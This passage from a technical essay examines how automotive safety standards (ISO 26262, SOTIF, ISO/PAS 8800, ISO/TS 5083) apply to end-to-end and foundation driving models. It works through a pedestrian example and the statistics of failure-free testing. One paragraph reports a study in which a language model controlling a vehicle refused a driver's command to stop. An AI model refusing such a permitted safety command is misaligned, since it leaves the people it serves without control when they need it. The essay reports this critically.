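Severity runs from S0 to S3. A car that hits somebody at this speed may kill them, so severity is S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation, whether or not anything fails. In town, people who may cross are nearly always close by, so exposure is E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. No driver is watching, and a pedestrian already in the road can do little to avoid the car, so controllability is C3.

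S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, and no other combination does. If a supervising driver could brake in time in most cases, controllability would be C2 and the event would be ASIL C. That argument depends on how drivers behave, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, warn that drivers stop monitoring a system when they overestimate its intelligence, and lose skill as automation takes over.

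Like a SIL, an ASIL does not depend on the controller, so a model that misses one pedestrian in ten gets the same rating as one that misses one in a million. The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its path", and every requirement they derive from the goal inherits ASIL D.

### Where the chain of requirements stops

The chain works reasonably well for a learned component with a narrow job. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector in a conventional pipeline. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and convert this into a probability of missing any one sign. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs before it acts, and the car's stopping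 distance. The detector must therefore find a sign on the planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Even this leaves a gap, because the score doesn't show how the misses are spread across signs. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that misses three scattered frames per sign scores 95%, and the car still stops. But a detector gets the same score if it misses one sign in twenty completely, perhaps because a branch hides it, and finds the others in every frame. Engineers can close this gap by also limiting the misses per sign, because the detector has an output they can apply that limit to.

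With an end-to-end model, the derivation for the pedestrian might go as follows:

1. Safety goal: the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its path.
2. System requirement: the driving system shall request enough braking to stop short of the pedestrian.
3. Software requirement: the model's trajectory shall end at least two metres before any pedestrian in the path.
4. Unit requirement: some unit shall detect pedestrians at 40 metres, and another shall predict where they will walk.

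The fourth step fails because, as Salay and colleagues argue, the unit level "no longer exists" in an end-to-end system. Researchers may find parts of the network that seem to have distinct functions, but that structure emerged during training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning.

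The third step is difficult because, as TR 5469 also points out, nobody can fully define "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, note that an object more than eight feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and that a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs almost certainly is. Neither rule covers somebody in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind an object. The paper therefore proposes that a software requirement for a learned component should combine the strongest partial specification available with a specification of the data set.

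They also proposed requiring developers to use ordinary programming wherever they can specify the requirement completely. Developers can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with laser or radar sensors and signal processing. Since pedestrians are obstacles, the second requirement covers the first. However, the car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and needless braking can cause rear-end collisions.

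### What the Part 6 methods show

Part 6 methods give very different results for the inference code, which loads the network and runs it, and for the trained weights.

| Method | Inference code | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tracing | Links each function to a requirement, such as delivering a trajectory every 100 milliseconds | Stops at the model as a whole, since no group of weights corresponds to "brake for pedestrians" |
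| Code inspection | Finds bugs such as swapped colour channels or wrongly scaled images | Finds almost nothing, since reviewers cannot tell a good weight from a bad one |
| Branch coverage | Shows which branches the tests have executed, including error handling | Has no direct meaning, since the weights contain no branches |
| Unit test | Checks interfaces, timing and memory use against written requirements | Shows what the model does on the tested inputs |

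Reviewers can't usefully inspect a neural network because nobody can interpret its weights. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer could find bad logic in a readable pedestrian classifier even without a specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian is. Branch coverage works for decision trees. For neural networks, researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which measures how many of the neurons a set of tests activates. High neuron coverage doesn't show that the tests included a particular situation, such as a child in a dark coat at dusk.

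Unit testing is the part of ISO 26262 that applies best to a learned model. Interface tests and resource tests apply directly, and engineers can inject faults by randomly altering weights. Tests against requirements can check only what the partial specification covers. Salay and Czarnecki reject the remaining type, which compares a design model with the code. However, comparing the trained network with the compressed version that runs in the car would serve a similar purpose.

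They also conclude that Part 6 creates a problem for machine learning. It requires unit tests to demonstrate that the software provides its specified functionality, so at every ASIL the developer must carefully assess each failed test. Programmers can eliminate every error on a known input, but machine-learning teams normally accept some errors on the test set. A model that is right on 99.9% of 100,000 pedestrian images has 100 known failures to assess.

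A model may also pass a test for the wrong reason. For example, it might brake because it sees a zebra crossing while ignoring the person on it, and it would then fail to brake for people who cross elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, but this again depends on being able to interpret the model.

ISO 26262 is much easier to apply to the hardware that runs the model. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, report that a processor from Andes Technology, the D45-SE, received full ASIL D certification in 2025. It includes two cores that run the same instructions in lockstep, and a circuit compares their results to catch a random fault in one core. The comparison cannot detect a wrong trajectory produced by the model's weights, because both cores will compute the same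 trajectory.

### How many methods carry over

The two analyses by Salay's group are still the best-known attempt to count how many of the standard's software methods don't apply to machine learning. Both examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which the current edition replaced in December 2018, and assumed that developers use machine learning only for individual components within a programmed architecture. Their figures therefore describe an easier case than an end-to-end foundation model.

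In 2017 Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply at the unit level. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to learned components at all. Many of these are rules about program text, such as not using a variable name twice, which have no equivalent in a neural network. As in the annex of TR 5469, the techniques that transfer unchanged are mostly black-box ones, such as boundary-value analysis. The highly recommended techniques that transfer are concentrated at the lower ASILs.

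The 2018 report counted 83 methods and asked how many would survive if developers lacked either a specification or an interpretable model. Salay and Czarnecki gave a weight of 2 to each highly recommended method and 1 to each recommended method, and calculated the weighted share that remains usable, averaged over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
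|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the model is interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but the model is not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

A foundation model usually has neither a specification nor an interpretable structure. The table does not cover this combination, but its two rows limit the share of methods that could still apply. A method can be used only if it needs neither a specification nor interpretability, so at most 26% of the verification methods remain, and possibly none. For testing methods, the share is between 49% and 52%. An assessor would thus have about half the usual testing methods and little or no verification of the design.

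Later work has mostly tried to fill these gaps for particular components. Andreasyan and colleagues list several examples. In one, Iyenghar and colleagues propose adding testing methods for machine learning to ISO 26262. In another, the SMIRK project provides a complete safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK addresses nearly the same hazard as the example here, but its learned component performs only one narrow task.

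ISO (2024) has also published guidance, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which covers established kinds of machine learning but not the details of deep neural networks. The August 2024 draft included an annex with a gap analysis that tailors Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning. According to Hawkins, ISO 26262 still governs random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", while his worked example uses ISO/PAS 8800 to address errors caused by the model's own insufficiencies. The weights thus have their own lifecycle, built around data, measured performance and a safety argument.

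### Splitting the requirement between two elements

If nobody can develop the model to ASIL D, the developer can try to lower the level it needs. In ASIL decomposition, under Part 9, engineers assign the same safety requirement to two elements, so that both would have to fail before anybody gets hurt. The permitted splits are as follows, with the original level in brackets:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
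|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so two elements that each meet only part of it do not qualify. The elements must also be sufficiently independent. To show this, engineers use a dependent-failure analysis to look for common-cause and cascading failures, and they must prevent or control any they find. Decomposition does not relax the targets for random hardware failures, and engineers still integrate and test the combined elements at the original level.

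Freedom from interference is weaker than independence. It means only that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. Engineers have to show it when software of different ASILs shares a computer, much as they do for a segregated model at usage level D. Memory partitions, reserved processor time or a separate chip can provide it regardless of what the model has learned. But two programs that cannot interfere with each other are not independent if they share a camera, because both may fail when the sun shines into it.

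### Two learned channels

A developer might run two driving models side by side and claim the decomposition B(D) + B(D). Each model would then need evidence at ASIL B that it brakes for pedestrians without the other. The lower level doesn't help much, because a developer who cannot trace requirements into the weights at ASIL D cannot do it at ASIL B either. In Salay and Czarnecki's calculation, the share of usable methods has a standard deviation of at most three percentage points across ASIL A to ASIL D.

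The independence that decomposition requires is also doubtful. Two copies of one model fail together. Two different models may still share a pretrained base, public driving data, a camera, or a labelling company that marks wheelchair users inconsistently. If the suppliers do not disclose their pretraining data, the analyst cannot list the common causes of failure, let alone rule them out. Salay and colleagues recommended redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them could reveal possible failures. This is a sensible use of a second model, but it gives no protection when both models miss the same person, and it does not establish independence.

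### A model and its guardrail

The split D(D) + QM(D) looks more promising, because the model needs only ordinary quality management and Part 6 imposes no requirements on its weights. Engineers must develop the guardrail to ASIL D, as they would without the model, and it must prevent the collision whatever trajectory the model proposes. Under a strict reading, each element, including the model, must satisfy the requirement alone, and quality management cannot demonstrate that the model does. An assessor may not insist on this if the guardrail is sufficient, since the safety argument then does not rely on the model.

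Whether the guardrail is sufficient depends on how much the safety goal includes. Suppose it detects obstacles by radar and laser, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) the stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 18 metres

The guardrail can therefore protect a pedestrian it detects 20 metres away. If a child steps out between parked cars 10 metres ahead, the guardrail can prevent the collision only if the car is already travelling below about 36 km/h. In this design, the model is responsible for slowing down beside parked cars.

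The developer could make the guardrail limit the car's speed wherever a person might be hidden. The guardrail then becomes a planner with its own ASIL D requirements, and engineers must specify where people might be hidden. Alternatively, the developer could narrow the requirement to obstacles that are already visible. An ordinary program can meet this narrower requirement, but the hazard analysis will still contain a fatal event that only the model can prevent, and the model has no ASIL.

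The guardrail must also get its information from a source other than the model. In Salako and Muhammad's reference architecture, the safety monitor's inputs include object tracks and the driving channel's proposed trajectory. If the tracks come from the driving channel's own perception, the monitor will also miss any pedestrian the model misses, so the two elements are not independent. Giving the monitor its own sensors and detection software avoids this common cause of failure.

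Each decomposition covers only one requirement. A model that brakes hard for no reason in front of a lorry creates a different hazard, and a guardrail that can only add braking cannot prevent it. The developer has to rate that event, write a second safety goal and probably let the guardrail limit braking as well. The two goals conflict whenever the guardrail cannot determine whether an object is real.

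### Buying the model as a safety element out of context

Many car makers will buy a driving model rather than train one. ISO 26262 has a concept for bought-in parts, called the safety element out of context. A supplier develops the element without a particular vehicle in mind, assumes the safety requirements it will have to meet, and writes down assumptions of use. The car maker must then confirm that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. If they don't, it must change the vehicle or the element. For example, a microcontroller supplier can state the permitted supply voltage and require an external circuit that restarts the chip if it hangs.

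The concept applies only if the supplier followed ISO 26262, at a stated ASIL, for the requirements it assumed. Ward (2025), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, distinguishes such elements from off-the-shelf components without a safety pedigree. Most foundation models are in the second group. In either case, the car maker must show that the component can meet the safety requirements allocated to it, at their ASIL, and that it has architectural properties such as freedom from interference. Ward adds that the existing rules for qualifying software components were written for historical uses, while developers now want to use complex software such as Linux. ISO/PAS 8926, a separate document, covers complex pre-existing software, but ISO has not yet decided how to integrate it into the next edition of ISO 26262.

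A supplier that did follow ISO 26262 would still find some of the assumptions hard to write. Hawkins divides the description of a learned component's inputs into a syntactic part, which covers properties such as image size and resolution, and a semantic part, which covers the environment. The syntactic assumptions are straightforward, because the supplier can specify the camera's position and frame rate, require a fixed prompt, and forbid fine-tuning. Software in front of the model can enforce some of these assumptions. In Hawkins's example, it rejects images that are too dark or too noisy.

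The semantic assumptions are the problem. An assumption such as "urban roads in daylight at up to 50 km/h" is easy to write, but it covers some streets where the model may fail, such as those with unfamiliar school uniforms or life-size advertisements showing people. An accurate assumption would be that the streets resemble the training data in every respect that affects the model's behaviour. Nobody knows all of those respects, so the car maker cannot confirm it. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to report known insufficiencies and the part of the input space where each one occurs. A supplier can do this for failures it has found, but for a general model the list will be incomplete and may become outdated with every new version.

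If the car maker uses the model as the QM element beside an ASIL D guardrail, the safety argument no longer depends on most of these assumptions. The supplier then mainly has to state limits on computing resources, timing and message formats, which engineers can check. This is currently probably the most practical way to buy a foundation model under ISO 26262, provided the guardrail can meet the requirement alone.

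### The third edition

The 2018 edition remains in force, and ISO reviewed and confirmed its Part 6 in 2024. Work on a third edition is well advanced. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened ballots on the drafts of Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (guidelines). The Part 8 ballot lasts twelve weeks, so voting should end in early January 2027. The ISO record for Part 9 shows a working draft whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026. Its scope still includes decomposition, coexistence of elements and dependent failures.

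Ward gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) puts publication in the second quarter of 2028, but it also put the draft ballots in late 2027, about a year after they began, so Ward's date is at least plausible.

How much the new edition will cover AI is less clear. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reported plans to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to extend Annex C to cover the configuration of machine learning. In July 2026, Omnex still listed machine learning validation, including training data and drift, among the gaps for the committees to address. It also noted that Part 6 had attracted the most comments, about 300. The scope of the Part 8 draft does not mention AI and still excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it works when nothing is faulty.

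Much of the AI material may end up in a separate series, ISO 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. ISO registered a project for the first part on 7 October 2026 and has also registered a second part. The second part will contain general requirements and a lifecycle for any AI technology, and will leave the details of machine learning to later parts. Both projects are at the earliest stage, so the third edition of ISO 26262 will probably appear before the new series has any detailed requirements for trained weights.

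## Handling hazards that arise although nothing is broken

A driving model can miss a pedestrian while its processor, memory and software all work as designed. ISO 26262 deals with faults that make a system deviate from its intended functionality, and it assumes that the intended functionality itself is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers the cases where that assumption fails. These are probably most of the dangerous cases for a learned model. Its weights are what training produced, and nobody wrote down what it should do in every street, so there is often no specified behavior for it to deviate from.

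ISO concedes that these shortcomings could also be called systematic faults, as IEC 61508 would classify them. It treats them separately because the countermeasures differ. A programmer removes a bug by correcting the code, whereas a developer whose car missed a pedestrian can collect more training data, add a sensor or make the car drive more slowly. In its overview of causes, ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448, faults in the electronics and software to ISO 26262, and security attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. The same missed pedestrian could therefore fall under any of the three standards, depending on whether the cause was a gap in what the model had learned, a corrupted memory cell or an intruder in the car's network.

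### From triggering condition to harm

ISO (2022) uses the term functional insufficiency for two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developer asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's limited range or a slow computer. Either can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle and brakes. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor classification is the performance insufficiency.

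A learned model's training data stand in for its specification, so they determine whether a failure counts as a gap in the specification or as poor performance. If a model overlooks a person in a carnival costume and the data contain no costumes, the specification has a gap, and more data would probably help. If the data contain thousands of costumes, the model has performed poorly, and a different sensor would probably help. A developer who cannot inspect the data has no good way to tell which problem caused the failure.

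ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The developer shrinks area 2 by changing the design, and area 3 by searching for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Neither area will ever be empty, so the developer sets an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains. ISO gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics, and also allows qualitative criteria. The validation target is the evidence that would show that the car meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

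Retraining a model to correct one behaviour may make another worse, so a scenario can also move from area 1 to area 3 without anybody noticing.

### A pedestrian behind a reflective van

Suppose a driverless car approaches a parked delivery van with polished sides. A woman is standing at the van's rear bumper, visible only from the chest up, and is about to cross.

Under clause 5, the team describes the function and its operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends it to work. Here, those conditions are town streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. Under clause 6, the team identifies the hazard that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and sets an acceptance criterion of one resulting collision per 100 million km. It allocates a tenth of this, or one collision per billion km, to pedestrians partly hidden by a reflective vehicle. The tenth is a guess, because the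 team has to leave room for triggering conditions it has not found yet.

Clause 7 covers the search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The analysts' recordings show polished vans reflecting people on the opposite pavement. The car rightly ignores these reflections, but the analysts suspect that the model also ignores real people whose outlines merge with them. Staged trials with a dummy confirm this. When the sun is low and the dummy is half hidden, the model brakes too late once in 50 encounters. The triggering condition is the combination of polished van, half-hidden person and low sun. If the car meets it every 200,000 km, it will hit somebody every 10 million km. That is 100 times too often, so the team needs at most one failure in 5,000 encounters.

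Clause 8's remedies are modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to a driver and addressing misuse, although a driverless car has no driver to take over. The team adds staged images to the training data, which reduces late braking to one encounter in 500, and restricts the car to 30 km/h beside parked vans. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the guardrail, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 18 metres to 7.5, so the car can often still stop after the person has stepped clear of the van. If it stops in time in nine out of ten of the encounters where the model still brakes late, it fails once in 5,000 encounters. The team has to measure that rate in encounters that the retrained model gets wrong, because these may be the hardest ones, in which the person steps out latest.

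The team adds the new speed restriction to the specification and plans its tests under clause 9. Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Five degrees of concealment, four van surfaces, six positions of the sun and three walking speeds make 360 combinations. If the true failure rate is one in 500 runs, testing each combination once has about an even chance of showing no failures, so the team also needs simulation and recorded data.

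For clause 11, which covers unknown scenarios, the team drives the cars on ordinary routes without looking for vans in particular. They find that a glass bus shelter causes the same error. This moves the shelter from area 3 to area 2, and the team returns to clause 7. It takes statistics to determine how many kilometres without such a discovery are enough.

Clause 12 ends with a recommendation on release. The team could recommend release on condition that the speed restriction stays active and the car also slows down at bus shelters. After release, clause 13 requires the company to watch for and resolve new problems, such as those that arise when a delivery firm covers its vans in mirrored film.

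### Sensing and planning in one network

ISO 21448 organises much of the work on these hazards around a sense-plan-act model. Clause 10 has separate subclauses for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm, actuation and the integrated system. Suppose a car brakes late for a woman half-hidden behind a van. If the car uses a pipeline, engineers can check whether she was in the perception stage's list of objects. ISO 21448 calls a wrong value at that level an output insufficiency. An end-to-end model outputs only a trajectory, so engineers can't tell from a track test whether it missed her or detected her and predicted that she would wait. They need to know which, because more pictures of half-hidden people would help only if the model had missed her.

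When a model takes spoken requests, the wording of a request can also be a triggering condition. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model transcribes the driver's speech and a language model turns it into a command for the vehicle. They tried four general-purpose language models with 30 spoken commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. One model refused when told to stop, although no component had failed. Its developers had presumably trained it to decline harmful requests, and it applied that caution to a safety command.

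Response times also varied widely, from under 0.1 seconds for some models to many seconds for some of the more capable ones. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 70 metres in five seconds. ISO lists limited computing performance as an example of a performance insufficiency, so slow responses clearly fall within ISO 21448. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures exist, without estimating how often they occur. The tests used commands spoken live into a laptop microphone, so transcription may explain some of the errors. Newer models have since replaced all four.

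It can even be hard to agree on whether a scenario is hazardous. Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance*, gave three language models the same records of real street scenes with people near the car. The models disagreed on how severe the risk was, what evidence supported that judgement and what had caused the risk. The records had one entry per second, and a car at 50 km/h moves 14 metres in that time, so they may have omitted relevant details. Carvalho and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the scenes themselves. If a developer uses a language model to sort recordings into the four areas, the result will therefore probably depend on the model.

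### How ISO/PAS 8800 joins the two standards

According to ISO, PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to an AI system that estimates a battery's state of charge, and relies on ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 alone because the system has no complex sensors.

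ISO gives no detailed requirements for the product or the process because, it explains, the uses of AI are too varied and the state of the art changes too fast. The developer has to build an argument for the particular project, and the clauses describe what that argument should contain.

Clause 6 contains a causal model that traces errors to classes of root causes, and clause 7 sets out the AI safety life cycle. The life cycle begins when engineers assign safety requirements from the surrounding system to the AI system. They may have to change those requirements as they learn more about the model. In the van example, the team could not get the model below one failure in 500, so they changed the car's speed. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists identifying AI-specific hazards as part of this life cycle. ISO, however, leaves hazard analysis out of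 PAS 8800 and expects it to be done at the vehicle level.

### Requirements, architecture and data

Clause 9 covers the derivation of AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs:

- functional requirements
- safety requirements that engineers have allocated to the AI system
- a definition of the input space
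- safety-related properties of AI systems, such as robustness
- safety analyses
- insufficiencies that have come to light in operation

The van's input space would have to include half-hidden people beside reflective surfaces, and it would be allowed to brake late in at most one in 500 such encounters.

That figure came from splitting the car's permitted failure rate between the model and the speed restriction. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that this split has already been made. According to the framework, PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI component's error rates and other targets, but those standards do not provide them for cars that drive themselves under some conditions (Level 3). The criticism seems fair, because in the van example no target for the model could be set without first guessing about undiscovered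 triggering conditions.

Clause 10 and Annex G deal with architecture and training. The measures in the draft of Annex G include redundancy, detection of inputs unlike the training data, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and transfer learning (adapting a model trained for one task to another). Annex F, on identifying software units within neural networks, is the closest ISO comes to addressing the problem Salay and colleagues raised, that an end-to-end system has no unit level. The problem remains if engineers can identify units only by structure, such as a group of layers.

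Clause 11 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, which covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the van, the developer would start by analysing how the data could cause the error, such as through a labelling rule that skips people who are more than half hidden. The developer could then require 2,000 images of half-hidden people beside reflective vehicles, taken at different times of day, and have someone check the labels against the new rule. During validation, the developer would test whether 2,000 such images solve the problem on the road.

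### The assurance argument and operation

Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes as an activity that spans the system's whole life. Annex B provides a pattern for the argument. In the draft, this pattern includes assurance claim points, where the developer has to justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the van example, one such point would be the claim that staged trials with a dummy predict how the model responds to real people.

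The pattern in the draft and the detailed guidance in clause 9 are both for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. Language models instead learn during pretraining to predict the next piece of text. The pattern therefore suits fine-tuning a foundation model on labelled examples better than pretraining it.

Clause 14 calls for the developer to collect field data after release, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and validate and approve the system again after retraining. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor, FAME, that can help with part of this. FAME checks an AI component's behaviour against formal specifications while the system runs and logs every violation. Developers use the log to improve the model or the specifications, and it would also be useful evidence for an assessor. However, FAME can detect only violations of its specifications,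 so it would have missed the bus shelter case unless a specification already covered people behind glass.

### What ISO/TS 5083 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, replaced a 2020 technical report and covers the automated driving system as a whole, including much of what PAS 8800 leaves to others. Clause 6 covers risk acceptance criteria and safety requirements, and one of its example solutions connects the two by classifying incidents. Clause 8 covers validation, with an example that computes collision rates. Annex B applies PAS 8800's approach to automated driving.

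These parts partly answer the criticism in the *Safety integrity framework*, published a month earlier. They give developers a worked example of how to get from a criterion for the vehicle to requirements for the driving system, though developers may choose another route. ISO also has developers state what they need from people and organisations outside the car. Examples include instructions for rescue crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. This matters for the van scenario if, for example, the operator has to clean the cameras every morning.

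The document, published in April 2025, exempts any driving system that was already in operation or under development at that time. A company that had already started developing its driving model can still choose to follow the document.

### Pretraining data that nobody can describe

ISO's PAS 8800 applies to foundation models because its scope includes any trained model that affects safety in a series-production car. But it does not focus on the details of deep neural networks, and it gives developers little specific help.

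Clause 11 is the hardest to apply, because a car maker that buys a model can usually describe only the fine-tuning set. Pretraining may also have taught the model to discount faint figures in shiny surfaces, because web images contain many shop windows, mirrors and polished cars in which the visible people really are reflections. The model could continue to do this after fine-tuning. Feakins and colleagues regard the move from traceable data to web-scale training as a fundamental shift for makers of safety-critical systems, because the industry is used to controlling a model from data collection to testing.

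For a known triggering condition, the origin of the behaviour mostly does not matter if the car behaves well in tests. The team can measure how the model behaves near polished vans without knowing what it saw in pretraining, provided the test scenes were not part of it. The *Safety integrity framework* supports this to some extent, since its statistical methods turned out to be largely applicable whatever the technology, with extra care about overfitting.

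The reply is much weaker for unknown scenarios. Looking for gaps in the training data is one of the few systematic ways to find triggering conditions before somebody gets hurt, and it requires a description of the data. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also becomes harder, because the detector has to compare them with a reference set. If that is the fine-tuning set, the detector will raise an alarm for an escaped horse, which the model may handle well thanks to pretraining. The developer can't use the pretraining corpus instead, because they don't have it. The lack of a data description therefore does the most harm in area 3, where tests are also least informative.

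A foundation model can affect safety even if it never runs in the car. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling platforms that use SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in images, with people checking the results. If such a tool outlines a van and the pedestrians half-hidden behind it as one object, and the checkers miss the error, those pedestrians will be missing from both the training and test labels, and the driving model will get a good score for ignoring them. Clause 15 of PAS 8800 covers confidence in development tools, but ISO's scope statement excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI.

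### Proposals to close the gap

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm propose turning the dataset properties in PAS 8800 into measurable limits. They would link each limit to a safety requirement and to evidence that the dataset meets the limit. They combine this with a "data flywheel", in which cars in service flag wrong predictions, annotators relabel the scenes, and the company retrains and redeploys the model. For the bus shelter, this would produce the missing images within weeks.

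The method depends on owning the data, so it can make a fine-tuning set traceable but not a corpus that the supplier keeps private. It also suits perception better than end-to-end driving, because a half-hidden person has a correct label, whereas an end-to-end model may learn from what a human driver did. If the driver passed the van at 50 km/h and nobody stepped out, the model learns to do the same. Some newer datasets attach a chain of reasons to each driving decision, which could help, but somebody would have to check the reasons.

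Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, consider a car maker that has no control over the model's data or training. They separate upstream assurance, which concerns the general-purpose model, from downstream assurance, which concerns its use in a particular vehicle. Their argument covers selecting a model, evaluating it in its intended use and surrounding it with guardrails. They also review the methods that PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. A car maker can run adversarial and robustness tests itself and can write instructions into the model's prompt. Shaping the model through human feedback is expensive, and mostly only the supplier can do it.

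The proposal's safety argument is visibly incomplete. Consistent errors in the test commands mean that a car maker would have to fine-tune the model thoroughly before using it, and how a safety monitor would work is unresolved. The proposal replaces evidence about pretraining data with evidence about behaviour, which is reasonable when a car maker can get nothing else, but the behavioural evidence covers only situations that somebody chose to test. A supplier could help by searching its corpus on request, for instance for people beside reflective vehicles, and reporting the counts without releasing the images. The car maker would still have to trust the supplier's search, but it could ask about each triggering condition it had thought of.

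### Revisions under way

ISO has begun to revise all three documents. It marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and the second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. At that point, ISO still listed the scope of the 2022 edition. It marked TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication.

PAS 8800 followed on 10 February 2026. ISO has abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part version, and the new ISO 8800 series appears to be replacing it. ISO has also been working since June 2026 on a technical report, TR 25016, about applying PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will leave machine learning to later parts, so specific rules on pretraining data will probably have to wait for one of those, unless TR 25016 includes a pretrained model among its use cases.

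## Measuring how often the system fails

An engineer who cannot divide a model into parts can still run the whole car or robot and count how often it does something dangerous. This requires a clear definition of a dangerous event and a very large amount of operating time, but no specification of the weights or description of the pretraining data.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue for measurement within functional safety. They find it odd that IEC 61508 accepts recommended methods in place of a demonstration that software meets its reliability target. They know of very few cases where anyone has given assessors such a demonstration, and they think it should be routine. Their argument is stronger for a learned model, because many of the recommended methods don't work on one.

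### How long a failure-free run has to be

Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability p in any hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

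(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3/p approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours. Showing that it is below one per ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, takes 30 million. For 99% confidence, the requirement is 4.6/p instead of 3/p. A single robot working day and night would need 342 years to complete 3 million hours, and 1,000 robots would need about four months. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement for 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p.

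Ladkin and Littlewood accept this calculation only if the developer detects every failure and future inputs have the same distribution as those in the record. They insist on "identical" rather than "similar" because a rare input that never occurred in the record can cause a failure every time it occurs. Hidden dependencies cause a related problem. In one assessment they describe, a developer was sure that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. A robot that carries out a request in one wording but fails when a synonym is used is at least as exposed to this problem.

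### The classic results

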